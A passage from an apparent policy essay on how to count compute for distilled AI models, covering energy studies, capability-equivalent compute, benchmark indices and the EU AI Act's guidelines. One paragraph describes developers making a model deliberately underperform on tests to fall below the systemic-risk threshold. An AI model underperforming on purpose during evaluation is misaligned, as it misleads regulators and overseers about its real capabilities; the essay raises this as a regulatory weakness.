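| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh (0.99) | 42.5 kWh (0.82) | 40.7 kWh (0.85) |

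The teacher used 11 kWh to produce the soft labels and 10.6 kWh to write the answers, whatever the student's size. For the smallest student, the soft labels took about twice as much energy as the training. The distilled students needed slightly less energy for their own training because they stopped improving sooner. A developer who counted only that stage would conclude that distillation saves energy, but the full process used more energy in every case.

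Reusing the teacher's output can reverse this. Lambert and Luccioni calculate the number of students at which distillation breaks even as

students needed = teacher's energy / (energy of ordinary training − energy of distilled training)

For the 13-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's answers, the break-even point is 10.6 / (33.15 − 28.65), or about 2.4, so three students are enough. The 1-billion-parameter student requires twelve. The formula ignores quality, though. The distilled 7- and 13-billion-parameter students scored well below the ordinary ones, so a developer who trained enough of them to break even would have saved energy but ended up with worse models.

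The study's boundary includes the teacher's forward passes but excludes the teacher's training and the students' pretraining. Even the ordinary students benefited from an earlier teacher, because one of the three datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The study counts no energy for writing those solutions. In effect, it applies the cut-off rule to the old synthetic data but counts all the energy used to generate the new data.

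Including the teacher's training would change the result. Morrison, Smith and Strubell estimate that training the shared base of Olmo 3 32B, a later model of the same size as the teacher, took about 1.5 million kWh. Distillation with soft labels saved 3.1 kWh on the training of each 13-billion-parameter student. At that rate, it would take about 490,000 students to save the energy used to train such a teacher.

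Energy, like GPU-hours, is a poor substitute for a FLOP count. With soft labels, training the 13-billion-parameter student took less than six times as much energy as training the 1-billion-parameter student, although by the 6nd formula the larger model needs 13 times as many operations per token.

Lambert and Luccioni recommend that developers report energy both for the student alone and for the whole process, and state how often they expect to reuse the teacher's output. They also want shared datasets to include a record of the energy used to make them. If that record also listed the teacher's size and the number of tokens it processed, counting rejected ones, later developers could calculate the generation compute even for data they had bought or downloaded.

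## Capability-equivalent compute

Capability-equivalent compute is the amount of compute that a conventionally trained model would need to match the student's test score. It is based on the student's results rather than on a record of generation compute, which, even if complete, would not show how much the student had learned from the generated data.

To calculate it, a regulator takes models trained without a teacher, fits a curve to their scores and training compute, and finds the point where the curve reaches the student's score. Suppose the curve is

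score = 10 × log10(FLOP) − 200

Solving for the compute gives

capability-equivalent compute = 10^((score + 200) / 10)

If the student in the worked example scores 48, its capability-equivalent compute is 10^24.8, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 13 times its own training compute of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An ordinary model trained with the same compute as the student would score only about 37.

Small errors in the score become large errors in the compute estimate, because every ten points on this curve correspond to a tenfold change in compute. If the student's score could be off by two points either way, its capability-equivalent compute lies between 4.0 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range reaches the European threshold for systemic risk.

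The calculation ignores the student's ancestry, so the regulator doesn't need to know which model was the teacher, how many tokens it wrote or how many other students it had. A weak student of a huge teacher gets a low figure, whereas full inheritance would rank it above the teacher. But nobody performed the 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the figure can't be used to account for resources, and it is poor evidence of how rich the developer is.

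### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed this conversion to compare improvements measured on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques such as web browsing, better prompts and learning from a teacher. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

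1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In the example above, the gain from distillation is 13. Multiplying a model's actual compute by its gain gives its capability-equivalent compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, so they could often establish only a lower bound on the gain. For example, if a small model with a technique beats a larger one that took 26 times as much compute, the gain is at least 26. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the same method to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

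AI companies used a related idea in their early safety policies called effective compute, which adjusts a model's actual compute for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for them after a twofold increase. The companies used effective compute to decide when to test a model, and relied on the tests to judge how dangerous it was.

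Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made the conversion for many models at once. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. One component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%.

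Within a family, where a developer mostly changes the scale and keeps the training recipe the same, the main component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose one family, Meta's Llama 2, as the reference and calculated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model:

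log(equivalent FLOP) = (P − b) / w

P is the model's capability estimated from its scores, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the Llama 2 line. Because the formula needs only test scores, it works even for models whose developers don't disclose their compute. The sample included Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic data. On several tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, capability measured this way predicted the results of stronger models much better than actual FLOP did. This is good evidence that a performance-based figure would predict capability better than the student-only count.

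A regulator couldn't simply adopt the Llama 2 line. The smallest model in the family took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The largest has ten times as many parameters and trained on the same amount of text, so it took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. To assess a student near the European threshold, the regulator would have to extend the line to more than ten times the largest model's compute.

### One scale for many tests

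Models have often taken different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65 in its strongest setting.

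Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The units are arbitrary. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 (medium setting) scores 150.

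Neither scale is in FLOP. To connect capability with compute, Ho and colleagues use

C = k · ln(FLOP) + b

The estimates of k for three generations of Llama models are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. If a student's capability exceeds a reference model's by x, the student's capability-equivalent compute is the reference model's compute multiplied by e^(x/k).

The formula makes it possible to express the index's error ranges in compute. In figures from Epoch AI, o1 and o3 are 4.4 index points apart, and in the paper they are 0.23 units apart, so one index point is worth about 0.05 units. This is a rough conversion, because the paper and the index use different data. With the average k, the 90% intervals come out as follows:

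| Model | Index score | 90% interval | Top of interval / bottom, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | about 5 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | about 2.4 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | about 2.7 |

The last column leaves out the uncertainty in k, which matters more the further the student is from the reference model. A student 0.3 units above the reference model would have a capability-equivalent compute 4.5 times the reference model's if k is 0.20, and 12 times if k is 0.12. An error of this size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

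Distillation can also distort the reference curve, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated the relationship between capability and compute. They could not explain the low k for Llama 3.1, whose smaller models were not distilled as far as they knew. If a developer distilled only the small models in a reference family, those models would score higher than their compute implied, which would flatten the curve. A regulator using that curve would overestimate the compute equivalent to high scores. Conventional models for the curve will become harder to find as more developers train on other models' output.

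Companies can also build their own versions of the index. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A law would therefore have to specify the tests and the reference models, or two companies could report different figures for equally capable students.

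### Orca and Ministral

Davidson and colleagues give an estimate for Orca, a distilled model. Its developers started with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, whose pretraining had taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. They fine-tuned it on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using about 2.5% as much compute as the pretraining. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests.

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute. Davidson and colleagues assumed that it was more than GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP and less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's. That gives a gain of 4 to 24, with a middle estimate of about 10. Orca's capability-equivalent compute is therefore around 8 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Under full inheritance, its total would be about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because its teachers included GPT-4. The two results differ by a factor of more than 25 and lead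 to different legal classifications.

The comparison with ChatGPT is crude because the two models differ in architecture and training data. Some of the gain attributed to distillation could come from these differences.

For Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen 3 14B can serve as the reference. Qwen took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it scored higher than the student on one of the three tests compared earlier and lower on the other two. The student's capability-equivalent compute is therefore roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A single reference model doesn't show how scores change with compute, so the remaining differences in score can't be converted into FLOP.

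Better estimates would require more models of known size and training data. In a discussion of the index, Epoch AI notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that its test results are less complete for small models because it prioritizes frontier models. Both gaps matter here because most students are small and the reference curve should ideally include recent models.

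### The curve moves every year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, so the reference curve shifts. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute falls about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no change to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements in post-training. It contrasts this with an older estimate of threefold a year, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023.

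Suppose the figure of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the student in the worked example came from a 2023 curve. Later curves would give the same student much lower figures:

| Annual fall in required compute | 2023 curve | 2024 curve | 2025 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 |

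A law that used this measure would have to fix a base year, and ordinary models would then also get figures far above their actual compute. At sixfold progress a year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model of 10^25 FLOP with about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP and no teacher. A threshold in 2023 FLOP would therefore cover more models trained with little compute each year. That may be desirable if the risk depends on a fixed level of capability. However, Erben and colleagues recommend singling out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and such a threshold would do that poorly.

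Updating the curve every year keeps an ordinary model's figure close to its actual compute, but an old student could then drop below the threshold without losing any ability. The law could prevent this by using the curve from each model's release year.

The reference models must also be trained efficiently. Davidson and colleagues define the gain relative to compute-optimal models, which are trained with the mix of parameters and data that gives the best result for the compute. They warn that some of their estimates don't meet this condition. For example, Google's largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which made the gain from step-by-step prompting look larger than it was.

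Developers often train small commercial models on far more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. If estimated from a compute-optimal curve, such a model's capability-equivalent compute would be lower than its actual training compute, even if it had no teacher.

### How far test scores can be trusted

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach a perfect score. The slope of Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction, so the curve is almost nine times steeper at 50% than at 97%. If one point near 50% changes the compute estimate by 26%, as on the hypothetical curve above, one point near 97% changes it roughly sevenfold. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep a perfect model below 100%.

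Combining easy and hard tests reduces this problem, but the difficulty of the hardest tests is itself uncertain. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

The choice of test can matter even more than measurement error. Davidson and colleagues examined Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers. They estimated that fine-tuning was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 on GSM8K, 67 on a set of university course problems and 1,700 on MATH. They considered some of the highest estimates implausible and suspected that the straight-line relationship between scores and the logarithm of compute did not hold. A very high gain can also mean that ordinary training barely improves performance on that test, which makes the conversion meaningless.

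Distilled students may also match their teachers on tests but not on other work. Davidson and colleagues cite research by Gudibande and others suggesting that this kind of training may improve only the tasks its data covers, which would make the student less general than its teacher. They were unsure how much this mattered, because Orca seemed remarkably general. Even within mathematics, the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1 came much closer to its teacher on MATH than on AIME, so a reference curve based on MATH would probably have overstated its mathematical ability.

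There is too little evidence to say how general student models' abilities usually are. A regulator could reduce the risk by using new, unpublished tests, which developers would find harder to target when choosing a teacher's prompts.

A single index can also hide specialized abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A student trained for one dangerous task could have a low average score, and therefore a low capability-equivalent compute, even if it was very good at the task that concerned the regulator.

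Scores also depend on how the model is run. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at programming after researchers placed it in a program that let it try many solutions and reflect on its failures. They estimate that this used about 80 times as much inference compute and improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than tenfold. Regulators would therefore have to specify the tools and the amount of inference allowed in each test.

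Developers could exploit the tests by making a model underperform. On the hypothetical curve, a drop from 51 to 49 points lowers the student's capability-equivalent compute from 1.3 × 10^25 to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it below the European threshold. Erben and colleagues also warn that the model a regulator evaluates may differ from the one the company later deploys. Independent testing would help, but testers would have difficulty proving that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails might succeed with a better prompt.

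### Before training there is no score

A developer can calculate 6nd while planning a training run, but measuring capability-equivalent compute requires testing the trained student. The measure therefore lacks one of the main advantages of compute thresholds. If the law relied only on capability-equivalent compute, the regulator would learn that a student was above the threshold only after the developer had finished training it.

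A forecast could fill part of the gap. The scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues predicts a student's error before training, partly from its teacher's error, and a developer could then look up the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal for developers to predict their models' test results before full training, so that regulators could judge how well the developers understood their models. But such a forecast would again require information about the teacher, and it would be less reliable for fine-tuning on generated text than for training on the soft labels that Busbridge and colleagues studied.

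### Why not just use the score?

On the hypothetical curve, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a score of 50, so "capability-equivalent compute above 10^25 FLOP" and "a score above 50" describe the same models. Once the regulator has fixed the tests and the curve, converting a student's score to compute adds no information about the student and can't change its classification.

Conversion has some practical benefits. A converted score is easy to compare with the thresholds in existing laws, which are set in FLOP. Conversion also puts results from different tests in a common unit, as Davidson and colleagues intended. If the regulator replaces an outdated benchmark, it can find the score on the new one that corresponds to the same compute.

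However, the figure of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is an estimate that depends on the tests, the reference models and the base year, and readers might mistake it for a record of operations performed. It is also subject to every weakness of benchmarks and to the uncertainty of the curve.

Ho and colleagues also convert capability into a unit other than FLOP, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Their capability estimates explained about 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Legislators would probably find it easier to relate risk to a task that takes a person four hours than to a number of hypothetical operations.

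If the aim is to regulate capability, I would set a threshold directly on test performance, which the EU AI Act already allows through designation. Converting test performance to FLOP is more useful when a regulator wants to compare a model's performance with the compute its developer declared.

### Models that perform too well for their compute

Erben and colleagues propose this more modest use as a check for hidden training runs. In principle, a regulator can estimate training compute from benchmark scores without any sensitive technical information. They suggest spot checks of models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold. The check should combine many tests, because compute predicts average performance much better than performance on any one task.

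To apply it, the regulator divides capability-equivalent compute by declared compute. Suppose it investigates any model with a ratio above ten. The result for the student in the worked example depends on which operations its developer declares:

| Compute declared | Declared total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8 × 10^23 | 13 |
| Student's training and generation | 4.48 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
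| Student's training, generation and teacher's training | 1.24 × 10^26 | 0.05 |

If the law counts only the student's compute, even an honest developer triggers an investigation. If it also counts generation compute, an honest developer passes the check, while one that conceals that compute fails. The check is therefore more useful for enforcing the broader rules, because it can reveal a teacher the developer did not report.

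It would still miss some cases. If the student scored 46 instead of 48, the ratio for a developer that declared only the student's training would fall to 8, below the cutoff. It would also produce false alarms, because training methods other than distillation can raise performance. Epoch AI reports that the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used only a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining.

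For this use, the reference curve has to be recent. At sixfold progress a year, an ordinary new model would have a ratio of 6 on a one-year-old curve and 36 on a two-year-old one, so a regulator with an outdated curve would investigate almost every new model.

Errors matter less here than they would in a threshold, because a high ratio creates no legal duties by itself. The regulator can ask the developer which teachers it used, how much text they generated and whether any training runs are missing from the declared total.

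## What the European Union counts

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the European threshold for systemic risk. A general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article does not define "cumulative". Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, the total includes computation used for work meant to make the model more capable before deployment. The recital's examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

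Legislators therefore rejected the student-only count, at least for this threshold, but did not settle whether to count the teacher's training. A company that trains a teacher solely to produce a student arguably does so to enhance the student's capabilities, in which case the recital would cover the teacher's training. The argument is much weaker if the company trained the teacher to sell access to it.

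Developers currently determine which compute to count using an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it does so based on its own interpretation.

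### The cumulative count

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The annex then deals with particular cases:

| Compute | Counted? | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Yes | 119 |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes | 120 |
| Training behind weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes | 121 |
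| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | 122 |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | 122 |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | 122 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | 122 |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | 122 |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | 122 |

The European Union applies the generation-only rule, with an exemption for public data and close to full inheritance for reused weights. The student in the worked example has a cumulative count of 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the threshold.

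In the Commission's example of discarded data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. However, paragraph 122 excludes data-generation experiments "that fail and whose results are discarded". If the developer in the worked example threw away all 2 trillion tokens and learned only that the prompts were bad, the 4 × 10^24 FLOP would not count, but the whole amount would count if it kept 1% of the text.

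Pilot batches are harder to classify. Suppose a developer generates a batch of text from each of ten sets of prompts and keeps only the tenth batch. The other nine could be failed experiments, because the staff learned from them which prompts to use, or discarded samples, because the developer chose the best batch of ten.

The annex does not mention soft labels, but the general rule should cover the forward passes of a teacher that scores existing text, because they contribute to the student's capabilities. The same reasoning applies to a teacher that scores the student's own text in on-policy distillation and to a reward model that grades answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, even one built for a single student, but not the compute used to run it.

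The annex doesn't cover codistillation clearly because it has no rule for operations with two uses. When Behemoth produced labels for Llama 4 Maverick during its own training, the same forward passes trained a parent model, a use that paragraph 122 excludes, and generated training data, a use that paragraph 120 includes. By the earlier estimate, counting these passes could put Maverick above 10^25 FLOP.

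### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission uses a narrower count to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicative criterion is that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. For this test, paragraph 118 limits training compute to the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. A developer uses the cumulative figure only when the model has systemic risk or when checking whether it does.

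The two definitions give different figures for the student in the worked example and for three variations on it:

| Student | Count for the 10^23 criterion | Cumulative count | Classification by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.48 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| Teacher scores all 10 trillion tokens and writes none | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.05 × 10^25 | General-purpose, presumed high-impact |
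| Student starts from the teacher's pruned weights | at least 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.24 × 10^26 | General-purpose, presumed high-impact |
| Student has only 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10^22 | 4.06 × 10^24 | Below the general-purpose criterion |

For the smallest student, generating the data took 67 times as much compute as training, but none of the generation compute counts toward the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models. If the developer had discarded so much text that generation took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the student's cumulative compute would exceed the systemic-risk threshold in Article 51(2). But that article applies only to general-purpose models, and this student does not meet the criterion. The developer could not rely on the compute figure alone, because the Commission still treats a model below 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range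 of tasks. A small student of a strong teacher might be such an exception.

Developers may use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. For the student in the worked example, a 30% error would bring the cumulative count to at most 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold of 10^25. The margin starts to matter at a reported figure of about 7.7 × 10^24, because the true amount could then reach the threshold. A developer who reports as much as 1.4 × 10^25 may have used slightly less than 10^25.

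The developer has to make the first estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. Synthetic data makes compute harder to estimate because the developer may not know in advance how much generated text it will reject. If heavy rejection pushed the count past the threshold, the two weeks would start when the developer knew this would happen.

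### Is a company's own student a new model?

Companies with systemic-risk models have to assess and mitigate risks throughout each model's lifecycle, so they need to know what counts as a single model. In paragraph 23, the Commission lists distillation, weight merging and quantisation (storing parameters with less precision) among the techniques that make this difficult. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and anything its provider develops downstream of that run belongs to the same model.

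If the student in the worked example is part of its teacher's lifecycle, its own compute count hardly matters. The Act presumes that the teacher has high-impact capabilities because it used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the student would share that status. The legal result would be the same as under full inheritance, but the teacher's FLOP would not be added to the student's total. The company could also treat the teacher and its 20 students as one model with one continuing risk assessment.

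But this student is probably a new model. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. The student's training starts from fresh parameters and uses 10 trillion tokens, of which the teacher generated only 4%, so it fits this definition. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) concludes that a provider creates a new model if it does another large pre-training run. On this reading, the student's classification depends on its own 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP.

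Students that reuse weights are closer to the boundary. Mistral pruned its teacher and then trained the result on up to 3 trillion tokens, which could be either further development or a second large pre-training run. This distinction matters less for the students' compute count, because paragraph 121 adds the compute used to train the reused weights in either case.

There is some evidence that the drafters of the Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the Act, thought of distilled models as separate from the originals but related to them. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the industry paper on the draft guidelines, the Code's third draft included distilled versions among "safely derived models". A company would not have to repeat its safety measures for such a model if the model scored no higher than the original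 on general benchmarks and met certain other conditions. This exemption would be largely unnecessary if a distilled model and its original always counted as the same model.

The lifecycle question also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the extension covers each model's whole lifecycle. A company that distilled an older teacher in 2026 could gain time by calling the student a continuation of the teacher. If the teacher were newer and above the threshold, the company would have reason to call the student a new model. The guidelines do not require it to take the same position in both cases.

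### Students made by other companies

Paragraph 23 covers only development by the provider or on its behalf. Another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

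DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 is an example, because it started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. By the rule of thumb, pretraining the Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third cutoff is about 1.2 × 10^24. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took less than 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the cutoff, but it made the model much better at mathematics. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says more generally that fine-tuning on little data can quickly change a model's capabilities, so a model could change significantly long before the one-third mark.

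A company that trains new parameters on text from someone else's model has not modified that model in any ordinary sense. Treating the student as a modification would also have the odd result of exempting some firms from provider duties. An outside firm that trained the student in the worked example would have no such duties, because it would fall far below the cutoff of a third of the teacher's compute, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet the same model trained without a teacher would be general-purpose under the 10^23 criterion.

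### The unreleased teacher

The guidelines may cover a company that keeps its teacher secret and sells only the students. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Making students for sale could be such a process, although the Commission does not list distillation as an example. Recital 97 goes further, saying that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", even when a company uses them only internally.

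On this view, the teacher in the worked example would need its own risk assessment, and there would be less need to count its training compute again for each student. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that this exception covers a teacher used only to develop other models. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a teacher that never leaves a data centre outside Europe.

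### Does the original model's compute carry over?

DLA Piper says that developers of distilled or quantised models must take into account the compute used to create the original model. It applies this to the 10^23 FLOP criterion and concludes that smaller variants of general-purpose models will still count as general-purpose.

For distillation into fresh parameters, paragraphs 118 and 122 contradict this. The 10^23 criterion covers only operations that directly update the student's own parameters, and training the teacher does not update them. Even the broader cumulative count leaves out the parent model's training. The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it also covers a model that learns from its own outputs. (The compute that trained such a model's parameters still counts as its own training, but the developer does not count it again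 because the model was also its own teacher.)

The summary is more accurate for quantisation. A quantised model has the same parameters in a less precise form, and if the original provider makes it, paragraph 23 treats both versions as one model. The law firm may have mistaken the lifecycle rule, which names both distillation and quantisation, for a rule about counting compute. This mistake would not change whether the student in the worked example meets the criterion, since its own training exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The version with 1 billion parameters is below the criterion, but the mistake would put it far above.

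### From the draft to the final text

The AI Office published a draft for consultation in April 2025. Several of the rules that affect students changed before July:

| Rule | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose criterion | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, with no exemption for public data | Counted unless the data is public |
| Training the teacher | Not mentioned | Not counted |
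| Accuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are valid | Within 30% overall |
| Provider's later work on its own model | Could create a new model above a third of the relevant threshold | No such limit |

Casper and colleagues, writing before the final text came out, list the draft as supporting the inclusion of teacher models used for distillation. Their reading goes further than the draft's wording. The AI Office wanted to count activities "directly feeding into the training of the model" and gave synthetic data generation as its example. One could stretch this to cover the teacher's training, but the draft also left out activities before the large pre-training run, and a teacher has usually finished its own training by then. The only earlier training the draft explicitly included was that behind combined or reused parameters. The final text therefore filled a gap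 in the draft and did not clearly reverse it.

The Commission explains some of its choices, including the exemption for public synthetic data. It raised the general-purpose criterion because the smaller models used to set the first figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. The annex gives no reason for leaving out the parent model's training.

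The most likely influence on the decision to exclude the parent model's training is the Joint Research Centre, which provided scientific evidence for the guidelines. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Centre, had recommended excluding both the training of data-generating models and the generation itself. The Commission could hardly exclude generation, because recital 111 names it, and Microsoft also asked unsuccessfully for that exclusion. Excluding the parent's training is also consistent with the treatment of reward models, where the Commission likewise counts the student's training but not the training of the models that helped it.

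The consultation may have had more effect on the draft's rule for modified models. Under that rule, a company modifying someone else's model would add the original's compute to its own when checking it against the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Industry objected that a tiny modification could push a model over the threshold, and the final text no longer has this rule. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company adds 2 × 10^24 by distilling a stronger teacher into it. The sum, 1.1 × 10^25, exceeds the threshold, but the modification used less than a third of the original's compute, so the second company does not become a provider under the indicative test.

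The draft also let developers use "reasonable estimates" for synthetic data that they had generated with another company's model or bought. The final annex has no separate allowance for such data, so a buyer who does not know the teacher's size may be unable to meet the 30% margin.

### Designation and rebuttal

The count creates only a presumption, and the Commission can depart from it in either direction. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the training compute and the types of input and output, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*.

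This is the Act's main remedy for student models that are more capable than expected for their compute, and such a remedy may become more necessary. CERRE (2025), a regulation think tank, warns that compute thresholds could quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and specialised small models improve.

Two of the listed criteria, parameters and compute, make a typical student look less risky than it is. The standard of comparison is also high, and it rises as the best models improve because the Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability. An 8-billion-parameter student that matched the leading models of two years ago would not meet this standard on capability, even if those models had been subject to the full set of duties at the time. Designation is therefore much better suited to a large student that nearly equals a current frontier teacher than to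 the student in the worked example.

A designated provider must comply from the moment the Commission informs it. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Developers of models above the threshold can argue that their models pose no systemic risk. If the teacher scored all 10 trillion tokens in the worked example, the student's developer would have to notify the Commission of about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It could submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training was not finished, to show that an 8-billion-parameter model falls well short of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Safety measures do not support the developer's case at this stage, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk and not as evidence that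 there is none.

### What developers have to document

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Developers must also give companies that build on their models information on the type, provenance and curation of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from both duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

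Providers, including those of open-source models, must publish a separate summary of their training content. Clifford Chance explains that the Commission's template covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning and has its own category for synthetic data. A provider that continues to train its model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

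The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but a regulator could use it alongside the compute count. If a developer lists a large amount of private synthetic data and reports a cumulative compute figure close to 6nd, the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask how much compute was used to generate that data.

### The position in late 2026

The counting rules appear unchanged since July 2025. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only one publication date, July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 28, 2026 in one place and July 18, 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion, so it probably misdates the 2025 text.

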